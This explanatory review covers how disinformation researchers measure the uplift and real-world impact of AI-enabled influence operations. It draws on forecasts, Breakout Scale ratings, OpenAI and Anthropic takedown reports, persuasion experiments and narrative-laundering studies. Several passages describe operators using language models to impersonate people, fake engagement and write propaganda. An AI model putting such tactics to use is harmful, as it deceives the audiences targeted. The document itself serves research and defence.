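# How disinformation researchers judge the real impact of AI-enabled influence operations

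## What did researchers expect AI to change about influence operations?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. Governments run such operations abroad, politicians run them on their own voters, and commercial firms sell them as a service. On September 11, 2014, for example, a group of apparently unconnected Twitter accounts began posting false reports of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The people behind the accounts also uploaded videos, linked to a special website, and sent alarming messages to officials and journalists. Technology companies and the US government confirmed only years later that the accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, an organization in Saint Petersburg whose staff posted under false identities.

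The definition follows *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues, 2023) and does not require the message to be false. A covert campaign that spreads only accurate news still counts, because it can deceive people about who is speaking or how many people agree.

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) uses the Louisiana hoax as one of its cases to set out the ABC framework, which describes an operation by its actors, deceptive behavior and content. In the hoax, the actor was the Internet Research Agency, the behavior was coordinating accounts to look like a spontaneous local panic, and the content was the false pictures and warnings. François argued that regulators focus on content because anyone can see it, while the social media companies hold most of the evidence about actors and behavior.

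The hoax did not need AI. When a campaign uses AI, researchers have to distinguish what the operators did from what AI added to the speed, scale or quality of their work (the uplift), and from how the campaign changed what people believe, discuss or do (the impact).

### Who studies these operations

The evidence comes from several groups that see different parts of an operation. The Stanford Internet Observatory spent five years investigating the abuse of social platforms. In 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* described a lab losing its staff and leaving election research, though Stanford denied shutting it down. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University. Graphika is a company that maps networks of social media accounts. Its *The #Americans*, published shortly before the 2026 US midterms,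 described pro-China accounts on X that posed as American voters. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, investigates campaigns from public material.

In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Jackson interviews Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub. They describe their work on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that relies on narrative laundering, in which operators invent a story and pass it through intermediaries until real people repeat it.

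The newest investigators work for AI providers, the companies that run models for users and can refuse requests or ban accounts. OpenAI's team had been publishing reports for two and a half years when it released *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. In a typical case, described that June in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had generated comments for covert campaigns. These investigators can see what an operator asked the model to write, which outside researchers usually cannot. This gives them the best view of the uplift, but they also have a stake in how it looks because the operator used their employer's product.

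### A forecast from before the cases

Researchers were worried about language models before ChatGPT. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory got research access to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could write plausible paragraphs on request. Renée DiResta, then the Observatory's research director, recalled in the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained* that its usefulness to propagandists quickly became clear. A first study, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), examined GPT-3 and concluded that such a model might greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation. In October 2021 OpenAI, the Observatory and CSET held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy. After more than a year of further research, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser, DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova published the result in January 2023.

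OpenAI helped write the forecast and was also one of the companies developing the technology. Sastry worked there, and Gentzel contributed as a contractor. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that some of them worked for AI developers and that this might bias their view. A developer has reasons both to play down the harm its product does and to play up what the product can do.

The report appeared weeks after ChatGPT's release and surveyed language models from September 2022 or earlier. The best of them became incoherent in long passages and could produce about 1,500 words at a time. CyberScoop's *Researchers*, a news story published the same day as the report, noted that nobody had yet found a language model being used in an influence operation. The authors had to reason from experiments and older campaigns, and they called their task "inherently speculative". They expressed high confidence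 on one point, that language models would be useful for influence operations. In the report's summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues went further and judged that the models "will likely transform online influence operations". OpenAI published the same sentence on its website.

### Actors: cheaper writing, more propagandists

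The authors considered each of the three parts of the ABC framework. For actors, they expected more propagandists of more kinds, because starting an influence operation would cost less. They also expected firms for hire to matter more, since a firm that automates its writing can charge less than one that doesn't.

Their reasoning came with a small calculation. Suppose a worker can write *h* posts an hour, or read and approve *r* posts an hour, and a share *p* of what the model writes is good enough to use. To get one usable post, the worker must read 1/*p* of them on average. If running the model costs next to nothing, the model saves money whenever

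*r* / *h* > 1 / *p*

If one in five AI-generated posts is usable, the operator breaks even when a worker can read five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is easy to do.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, a follow-up from August 2023, estimated the costs behind this argument. Press reports on Russian operations implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, which gives an expected cost of 44 cents per human-written post. Generating a post with a model costs at most 2.4 cents, not counting the cost of checking it. On these estimates, a model saves money once about a quarter of its output is usable, and a highly reliable model cuts the cost of content by up to 70%.

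The savings are less impressive in dollars than in percentages. At 44 cents each, 100,000 posts cost $44,000, so the largest saving is about $31,000. A government would hardly notice that amount, but a small party or a lone activist might, so the cost argument works better as a prediction about newcomers than about states that already run large operations. According to the same paper, writing may also cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels.

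Newcomers had already tried it. One researcher took a freely available model, trained it further on posts from the message board 4chan, and let it post there more than 30,000 times. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that if a student could do this, political actors could too.

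### Behavior: larger campaigns and new tactics

Under behavior, the authors expected three changes. Campaigns would grow, because the work of writing text would no longer limit their size. Familiar but laborious tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others, would take less work. Operators could also use new tactics, such as giving each reader a version of an article written for their age, location and politics, or having a chatbot argue with people one at a time.

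As evidence that AI could increase the scale of influence operations, researchers could point to a field experiment that sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and response rates were indistinguishable on others. GPT-3's emails were therefore convincing enough to get replies, though a reply doesn't show that a legislator would change their vote.

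There was less evidence for the new tactics. The authors cited a study in which talking to a chatbot affected people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and they supposed that a chatbot built on a language model might have a larger effect. The value of personalized articles depended on how much more persuasive they were than one good article for everybody, which the authors left open.

### Content: better text that is harder to catch

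Investigators have often caught operations through small mistakes, such as a misused idiom or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. They have also looked for "copypasta", the same wording repeated across many accounts. Researchers expected both kinds of clue to become rarer, because a language model writes fluently and can word each post differently.

They expected the same for long articles. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had run a news site called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists placed articles in real publications. The scheme failed when the fake journalists began to plagiarize one another and an editor asked why. An operator with a language model doesn't need to plagiarize, or to hire real freelancers who may ask questions.

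The authors also predicted that AI would make propaganda more persuasive, which went beyond the evidence. In one experiment, articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert propaganda campaigns. This supports the idea that AI could replace human writers, but doesn't show that it would be more persuasive. The authors mostly argued that AI would improve the writing of operators who know little of their target's language and culture.

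### Four places to intervene

Goldstein and colleagues looked for countermeasures by identifying what a propagandist needs. Someone has to build a capable model, the propagandist has to get access to it, the text has to reach people, and it has to affect what they believe. The researchers collected countermeasures for each stage, along with ways around them.

Developers could train a model to stick closer to the facts, but most successful operations start from something true, and carefully chosen true statements can mislead. The authors noted that a truthful model, used skillfully, might even persuade better than one that often produces falsehoods.

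At the access stage, AI providers could screen their users, cap how much each one generates and close the accounts of those who break the rules. But every provider has a commercial reason to be lenient, and operators can move to the most lenient one. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account that the maker could ban. A marketing firm with honest clients may get access and then also work for a propagandist. Restrictions still raise operators' costs while closed models are clearly better, but *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* found that the costs monitoring imposes on operators are sharply limited once open alternatives exist.

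AI providers could help slow the spread of content by working with social networks and other distribution platforms. A platform would flag suspicious posts, and the provider would compare them with its stored outputs. A match could lead to the user who generated the text, which could then help uncover fake accounts that the platform had missed. However, an operator can defeat exact matching by changing a few words, and looser matching is less certain and needs large batches of text. The method also fails in encrypted channels such as WhatsApp groups and has limited use on platforms that will not cooperate.

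The last stage is belief, where schools and other institutions could teach people to judge what they read. Some existing lessons tell people to look for repetitive accounts with no personal posts, but AI removes those signs. Lessons that stress how many accounts might be bots may lead people to dismiss anyone they disagree with as fake, and propagandists often want that kind of distrust.

The authors proposed judging each measure by its technical feasibility, its social feasibility (whether the law permits it, and whether those who must act have a reason to), its downside risks, such as censorship, and how far it would reduce the threat. For example, finding and deleting all AI-written text on the internet would remove the threat but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less. No measure they listed did well on all four criteria. They declined to rank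 the measures and concluded that there was "no silver bullet", only combinations that would need AI developers, platforms and governments to work together. Even those combinations would leave much of the problem unsolved, because influence operations can succeed without AI.

### What the forecast claimed about production and about impact

The predictions with evidence behind them were mostly about the production stage. Arithmetic and experiments suggested that text would become cheaper, more plentiful, more varied and harder to recognize. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) later confirmed that campaigns had gained speed and scale.

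The researchers were much more careful about impact. They suggested that language models might ease three constraints on campaigns: scarce resources, poor messages and early discovery. But they counted fake accounts and ways to distribute material as resources, along with writers, and a model that writes posts does not bring in readers.

Older campaigns also gave little reason to expect large effects. One study cited in the report compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. In the week the report came out, CyberScoop noted, another team found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's 2016 campaign and changes in attitudes or voting. In one exception, the agency used Facebook in 2016 to organize a protest and a counter-protest outside an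 Islamic center in Houston, neither of which would have taken place without it. The authors also thought an operation could do damage after it was exposed, by making people suspicious of genuine sources.

Goldstein warned at the time against "threat inflation", saying that just because language models were useful to propagandists did not mean that every operation using them would have a big effect. Almost four years later, state propagandists in Iran and Russia were using Anthropic's Claude. His co-author DiResta wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that it was still an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

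## How much attention have AI-enabled operations won?

It is hard to find out whether a campaign changed anyone's mind and much easier to find out whether anyone looked at it, so most of the evidence since the 2023 forecast is about attention. Investigators measure reach, the number of people who saw or could have seen an operation's material, and organic engagement, the likes, replies and shares from real people outside the operation. Most of the AI-enabled operations they have caught won little of either. The main exceptions came from operators who already had an audience or could use someone else's.

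### Telling real attention from fake

Anyone can see how many likes a post has, but not who is behind them, so investigators have to compare the visible numbers with what they know about the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation named Sneer Review that probably came from China. One of its TikTok accounts posted a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators generated 220 comments with ChatGPT, and the video displayed 199, so most of the comments on it probably came from the operators. A video on Facebook had more than 1,000 likes but no comments and only 21 shares, which suggested that the likes were fake too.

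Even honest counts make it hard to compare a TikTok campaign with, say, a network of fake news sites. Many investigators use the Breakout Scale for this, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
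| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Outsiders rarely know what the operators wanted to achieve, so Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, chose criteria that anyone can check as soon as the material appears. The ratings are meant to indicate probable impact, but only Category 6 involves a real-world result, and a call for violence qualifies even if nobody acts on it. An operation can reach Category 4 through an article in a national newspaper, even if the article doesn't convince any readers.

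*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, sets a much higher standard. It defines an effect as a change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign, and treats views and shares as intermediate evidence. The Breakout ratings that AI providers publish don't involve this comparison.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as the boost in capability that AI provides, or how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and breaks it down into speed, scale and depth. The definition comes from the paper's section on cyberattacks, where more capability often means more harm, but that may not be true of influence operations. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. With Claude's help, the sites published at least 8,913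 articles in about 20 languages. That is a large uplift in scale, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real people.

### What campaigns won before ChatGPT

Influence operations were already bad at getting attention. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (2022), DiResta, Cryst and colleagues from the Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab studied six networks that Twitter had taken down, three with technical links to China and three with links to Iran. The accounts posed as Americans, and 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes.

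The networks got very uneven attention. One Iran-linked network had only 16 accounts and produced 3.5% of the tweets, but it received about 1.36 million likes. Its most successful account joined a community of anti-Trump users who promised to follow one another back. The account gained 24,319 followers, and several dozen of its tweets passed 5,000 engagements. A China-linked network of three accounts posing as Floridians never got more than 78 likes on a tweet.

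Like counts can also understate an account's impact. 10Votes81, an Iran-linked account that posed as a progressive advocacy group, had 2,244 followers, and its best tweet drew 612 engagements. Yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a local NBC station in Washington quoted one of its tweets. The news coverage would rank higher on the Breakout Scale than thousands of likes within one community.

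These figures are a useful baseline, but they don't show what the networks would have achieved if left alone. DiResta and colleagues credited Twitter's staff with removing the networks before they gained significant reach. DiResta's rule for reading such numbers is that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. The 705,864 tweets are evidence of effort, and an operator with a language model can produce as many with much less work.

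### More material, mostly of low quality

By late 2025 there were enough AI-enabled campaigns for Graphika to compare several of them. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy chose nine operations, three for each part of the ABC framework:

- For actors, they chose Doppelgänger and CopyCop, two Russia-linked operations that run fake news sites, and Spamouflage, a pro-China network that has used AI-generated faces and news anchors.
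- For behavior, they chose Sneer Review, Falsos Amigos, which reposted Chinese state television's articles through supposedly independent sites, and Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels.
- For content, they chose the pro-Russia campaigns Operation Overload and Operation Undercut, and a set of YouTube channels on which imitations of celebrities' voices praised India.

The operators had used AI to produce much more material, but most of it was poor. CopyCop's sites sometimes published the AI prompt along with the article, and Falsos Amigos left the state broadcaster's logo on some of its images. Judging by public engagement figures, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that the campaigns still had limited ability to reach organic audiences, and that earlier expectations of sophisticated and convincing AI campaigns were "largely overstated". Those expectations included the 2023 forecast.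 Its prediction of larger campaigns held up well, so the criticism applies mainly to its predictions about quality and persuasiveness.

They also considered GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe a system for profiling users and writing messages tailored to them. That is close to the threat in the forecast. As of November 2025, however, Graphika had not seen compelling evidence of a campaign that worked this way.

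Shadow Play fits the general finding less easily. Its 30 or more YouTube channels posted over 4,500 video essays with AI-generated voices, mostly about China's superiority to the United States in technology and trade. The channels drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still judged that the network had failed to attract organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts.

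That is good evidence that few viewers cared enough to respond, but weaker evidence that few people watched, because many people watch YouTube without commenting. If only a tenth of the views were real, the videos still had 12 million real views, far more than most of the campaigns in this literature. Public data can't show what share of the views was real. The pro-India channels present the same problem on a smaller scale, since their view counts rose while likes and comments stayed scarce.

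CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

### OpenAI's ratings, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's first set of cases, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), covered five operations: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one by a commercial company in Israel. None scored above Category 2. Some of the operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look busier without bringing in readers. In an NPR interview carried by WFDD, Nimmo said the operators had new technology but still faced the old problem of getting people to fall for it.

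The June 2025 cases were similar, though harder to rate. Sneer Review's two TikTok videos together had 25,000 likes, and its main account's tweets typically got around 10,000 views. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3, assuming those figures were real, and said it would lower the rating if they turned out to be mostly fake.

Another operation, High Five, promoted President Marcos of the Philippines, and OpenAI linked it to a marketing company there. It posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, but none that the investigators found got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. Its operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets. They generated several hundred comments under one story, which had about 23,000. High Five received a Category 2 rating.

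OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contained higher ratings, including ratings at the low end of Category 4 for two operations because news sites had published their articles. It also contained the best evidence so far on why some AI-generated posts get attention. An operation called Fish Food supplied material to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, and to accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One of the operation's users asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The least viewed tweet got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, while the most viewed got more than 150,000 on an account with over 600,000 followers.

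OpenAI concluded that the follower count was more likely than the use of AI to have made the difference. This is reasonable, since the tweets came from the same model and prompt, but there were only six of them and their wording was not identical. Because AI wrote all six, the comparison can't show whether tweets written by people would have done better or worse on the same accounts. It suggests that operators who already have a large audience can use AI to write for it, but that AI doesn't remove the need to find readers for those who don't. OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top of Category 3.

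The same set of cases included figures from inside an operation. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The report's writer had no obvious reason to understate the results.

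Investigators also found what appeared to be part of the unit's campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. One of its YouTube channels had no video with more than four views. OpenAI did not give this operation a Breakout rating, and the posts against Takaichi did not appear to come from the company's models.

In June 2026 OpenAI returned to its lowest rating, Category 1, for the Chinese activity against US data centers and tariffs. It found little or no observable engagement with most of the posts. Some of the accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised, but no authentic account with a large following repeated this. OpenAI's ratings since 2024 have gone up and down, so they don't show AI-enabled operations steadily becoming more successful.

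### Anthropic's nine cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude, and rated eight of them:

| Main target | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | How the material spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One operator who also did retail marketing | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| Audiences on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, with matching X accounts | 2 |
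| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the MEK, an exiled opposition group | The group's own broadcasters and social media accounts | 2 |
| Iranians and foreign audiences | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, and other platforms | 3 |
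| Rural Bangladesh | One operator supporting the Awami League party | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics of the UAE | An operator linked to UAE government officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization | 3 |
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
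| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | People working for Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated |

Most of the material drew little or no authentic engagement. Anthropic found that it reached the most real people when state media distributed it by radio, satellite or television. In the Central African Republic, for example, the operator used Claude to help write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo. The Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up the station in 2017, and it already had a frequency and listeners.

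Four people used Claude to prepare news for Russian state outlets. Their work ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast on air. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, so the outlets' total audience should not be credited to AI.

### How far the record can be trusted

All of these cases come from operations that somebody caught, so they are a poor test of the 2023 forecast's prediction that AI would make campaigns harder to discover. *Cheap Tricks* is more likely to include an operator who leaves AI instructions in a headline than one who removes them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy could therefore show that many AI-enabled campaigns were clumsy, but could not estimate how many were not. Still, a campaign has difficulty winning a mass audience without attracting investigators, so the record is more likely to be missing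 competent campaigns of modest size than enormous ones.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said its cases were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. This selection could make the published operations look more impressive than average. But providers often catch operators early, which leaves a campaign little time to find readers. OpenAI thought it had intervened while Sneer Review was in its infancy, and Anthropic said it had stopped the LKM network before it could build an authentic audience. In such cases, a low rating partly reflects how quickly the provider acted.

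AI providers have trouble seeing what happens after an operation goes live. Anthropic acknowledged that it loses direct sight of operations at that point and has to rely on public material and other companies. The ratings also involve judgment, even when the evidence is the same. Anthropic rated LKM's network Category 2 because it saw no spread beyond the network's own activity. It rated the Bangladeshi operation Category 3 for appearing on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience there either. Nimmo's definition of Category 3 requires several communities as well as several platforms.

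High numbers are suspect because operators can fake them. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target received, and Anthropic saw a request to support the prime minister with one million artificial views on his account. The platform's dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official, but nobody outside could verify them. Anyone selling influence has a reason to show clients large numbers, whether or not real people are behind them.

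Private messages can win real attention that no public count records. The MEK-linked operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of those contacts at once. The contacts apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

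Anthropic put the operation in Category 2 because of how its public material had spread through the group's own media. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale works well only for campaigns that need to go viral. A conversation with one trusting contact would not raise an operation's rating, however much it changed that person's behavior.

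## Can an operation matter when few people engage with it?

Some researchers argue that likes and shares, which measure how people respond to an operation's posts, are often the wrong thing to count, because a reader can change their mind without clicking on anything and a story can keep spreading after people have forgotten the account that started it. If they are right, an operation could have an impact even though almost nobody liked its posts.

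The objection that an operation can matter even when few people engage with it is partly right. In experiments, AI-written propaganda persuades people who read it, and a Russian campaign has measurably changed what people discuss on X. But the experiments don't show how many people would read such propaganda in real life, and the study of the Russian campaign doesn't show what AI contributed.

### Persuading people who read the text

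*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 8,221 American adults. The researchers took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Of the respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompts and discarded articles that did not make the intended claim, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the original propaganda.

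GPT-3 is now many generations old. In a much larger experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 newer models. A conversation moved people's opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved them by about 16 points, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

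The 2023 forecast had left open how much operators would gain by tailoring messages to each reader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added less than one point. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect. These methods made the models' claims less accurate, but that would not deter most propagandists.

These are large effects, but the researchers paid people to read the articles or hold the conversations. Outside an experiment, the effect also depends on how many people see the material:

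average change in the population = share who read it × average change among readers

If a campaign targets a million people and one in a thousand reads an article as persuasive as GPT-3's, about 190 people would come to agree with the article's claim, a shift of 0.02 percentage points in the target population. Even this is probably too high, because real readers often agree with an article before they open it, they see opposing messages afterwards, and some of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month later, roughly 40% of the original effect remained.

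In the observational study *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans more than once during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. The amount and distribution of exposure may help explain this. In the last month before the election, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Trump, had the most exposure.

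Their study covered one platform and could have missed very small effects. It also doesn't directly test AI, because people wrote the posts. But it suggests that the agency's main problem was who saw its posts and how much other content those people saw, and a language model would not have changed either.

### Twice as many articles

There is better evidence on what AI adds to production. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia whose operators had started using AI partway through its life. The BBC and Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had exposed the site in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change and found that the site doubled its output and covered a wider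 range of subjects.

Publishing more articles might have lowered their quality, so Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which people judged articles from before and after the operators began using AI. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. Graphika found that most AI-made propaganda was low quality, but clumsy articles may still be no less convincing than what the operators published before.

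Because the researchers compared one site with its own past, anything else that changed at about the same time, such as its budget or staff, could account for part of the increase. The survey has the same limitation as the other persuasion experiments, because participants read articles that the researchers gave them. Some of the extra material may still have an effect without human readers, for instance when a chatbot repeats a planted story.

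In her October 2026 essay, DiResta accepted that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she left open the effect on public opinion. Her opening examples included Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Such work could help an operator a great deal without producing any posts for investigators to count.

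### Changing what people talk about

Linvill and Warren, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, think researchers have paid too much attention to beliefs and votes. In the interview published by Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill argued that Storm-1516 mostly tries to change what people talk about. He thinks this can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake the conversation they see online for public opinion.

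One of the campaign's stories claimed that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewelry and had gotten a sales employee fired. It appeared on the Nigerian news site The Nation and other African sites, then spread on social media. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* called the story a complete fabrication.

Soviet propagandists also planted stories in foreign newspapers. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) concluded that digital technology had allowed the old method to be used faster, more cheaply and in greater volume. They also noted that the campaign they studied, unlike the Internet Research Agency's, did not depend mainly on building large followings for fake social media accounts. Counting likes on such accounts would therefore miss most of what the campaign does. It is still running.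 DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described an attempt to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves, and noted that the operation had been publicly linked to Russian military intelligence.

In *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), the Clemson team tried to measure the spread of 11 invented stories about corruption by President Zelenskyy. Storm-1516 released them over about a year and a half. In these stories, Zelenskyy or his wife bought a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti sports car and other luxuries.

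The method relies on unusual words. Almost nobody mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before the campaign did, and it is hard to discuss the jewelry story without using the word. The researchers could therefore count posts on X without having to read millions of them. For each story they tracked

share = posts containing both "Zelenskyy" and the keyword / all posts containing "Zelenskyy"

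The researchers also counted variant spellings of the name. Suppose users wrote 500,000 posts about Zelenskyy in the week after a story came out, and 40,000 of them also contained the word "yacht". The share would be 8%. It had been close to zero in the weeks before the yacht story, so nearly all of that 8% would be due to the story. The actual average for the 11 stories was about 8% in the week after release, which Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate.

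This is some of the best evidence that a covert campaign changed something. The weeks before each story provide the kind of comparison that SKEMA Publika's standard requires, and that comparison supports a conclusion much better than a view count does.

But the result only partly supports the objection to counting engagement. People who post about a yacht are engaging with the story, even if they never interact with an account the operators control. Storm-1516 did get attention, but the researchers had to look beyond its own accounts to find it.

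The 8% also needs careful reading:

- A post that debunks or mocks the yacht story contains the same keyword as one that believes it. The researchers read a large sample of posts to check for problems, but a keyword count can't measure belief.
- The operators' paid influencers write posts too, and some of the other accounts may be fake. The share is not a count of real people who were fooled.
- The average could come from 11 moderately successful stories or from a few hits and many failures. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and people are more likely to document a story that spreads.
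- The figure is a share of the posts about Zelenskyy on X, which is a small part of what people discuss about the war.

The researchers also looked at Google searches for the stories, which show some curiosity outside X. But the searches don't show what people concluded, or whether any politician mistook the posts for public opinion.

The calculation also does not measure what AI contributed, because it compares X before and after a story rather than comparing stories made with and without AI. To measure that, researchers would need to know how the operators made each story and how far it would have spread if they had worked without AI.

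### Fake institutes and fake journalists

OpenAI's investigators can see more of how an operation used AI. In August and October 2026 they exposed three operations that hid behind apparently independent organizations or journalists:

| Operation | What the audience saw | Main use of ChatGPT | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | An "expert community" in Israel | Social media posts promoting its website | Low end of Category 3 |
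| Dark Clark | A research center on India and Latin America | Reports to the operators' superior | Category 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Seven freelance journalists | Polishing articles and writing to editors | Category 4 for articles, Category 2 for comments |

The first two came from Russia and the third from Iran. The two Russian fronts looked similar but worked very differently.

The Burke Institute used other people's names and work to appear credible. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that was favorable to Russia. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Most of the institute's social media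 posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thought the infrastructure mattered more than the audience. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026), she pointed out that the operators had tried to place invented papers on real academic hosting sites, as Meta had discovered. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. The article's summary credits ChatGPT with helping to build the institute, but OpenAI's evidence supports a smaller role. ChatGPT wrote the advertising, but OpenAI's models did not produce the site's articles or country reports. An impressive front is only a potential threat until someone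 takes its work seriously.

Dark Clark's front, the Social Research Center, did real research. The operators used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center had published more than 60 articles, many of them original.

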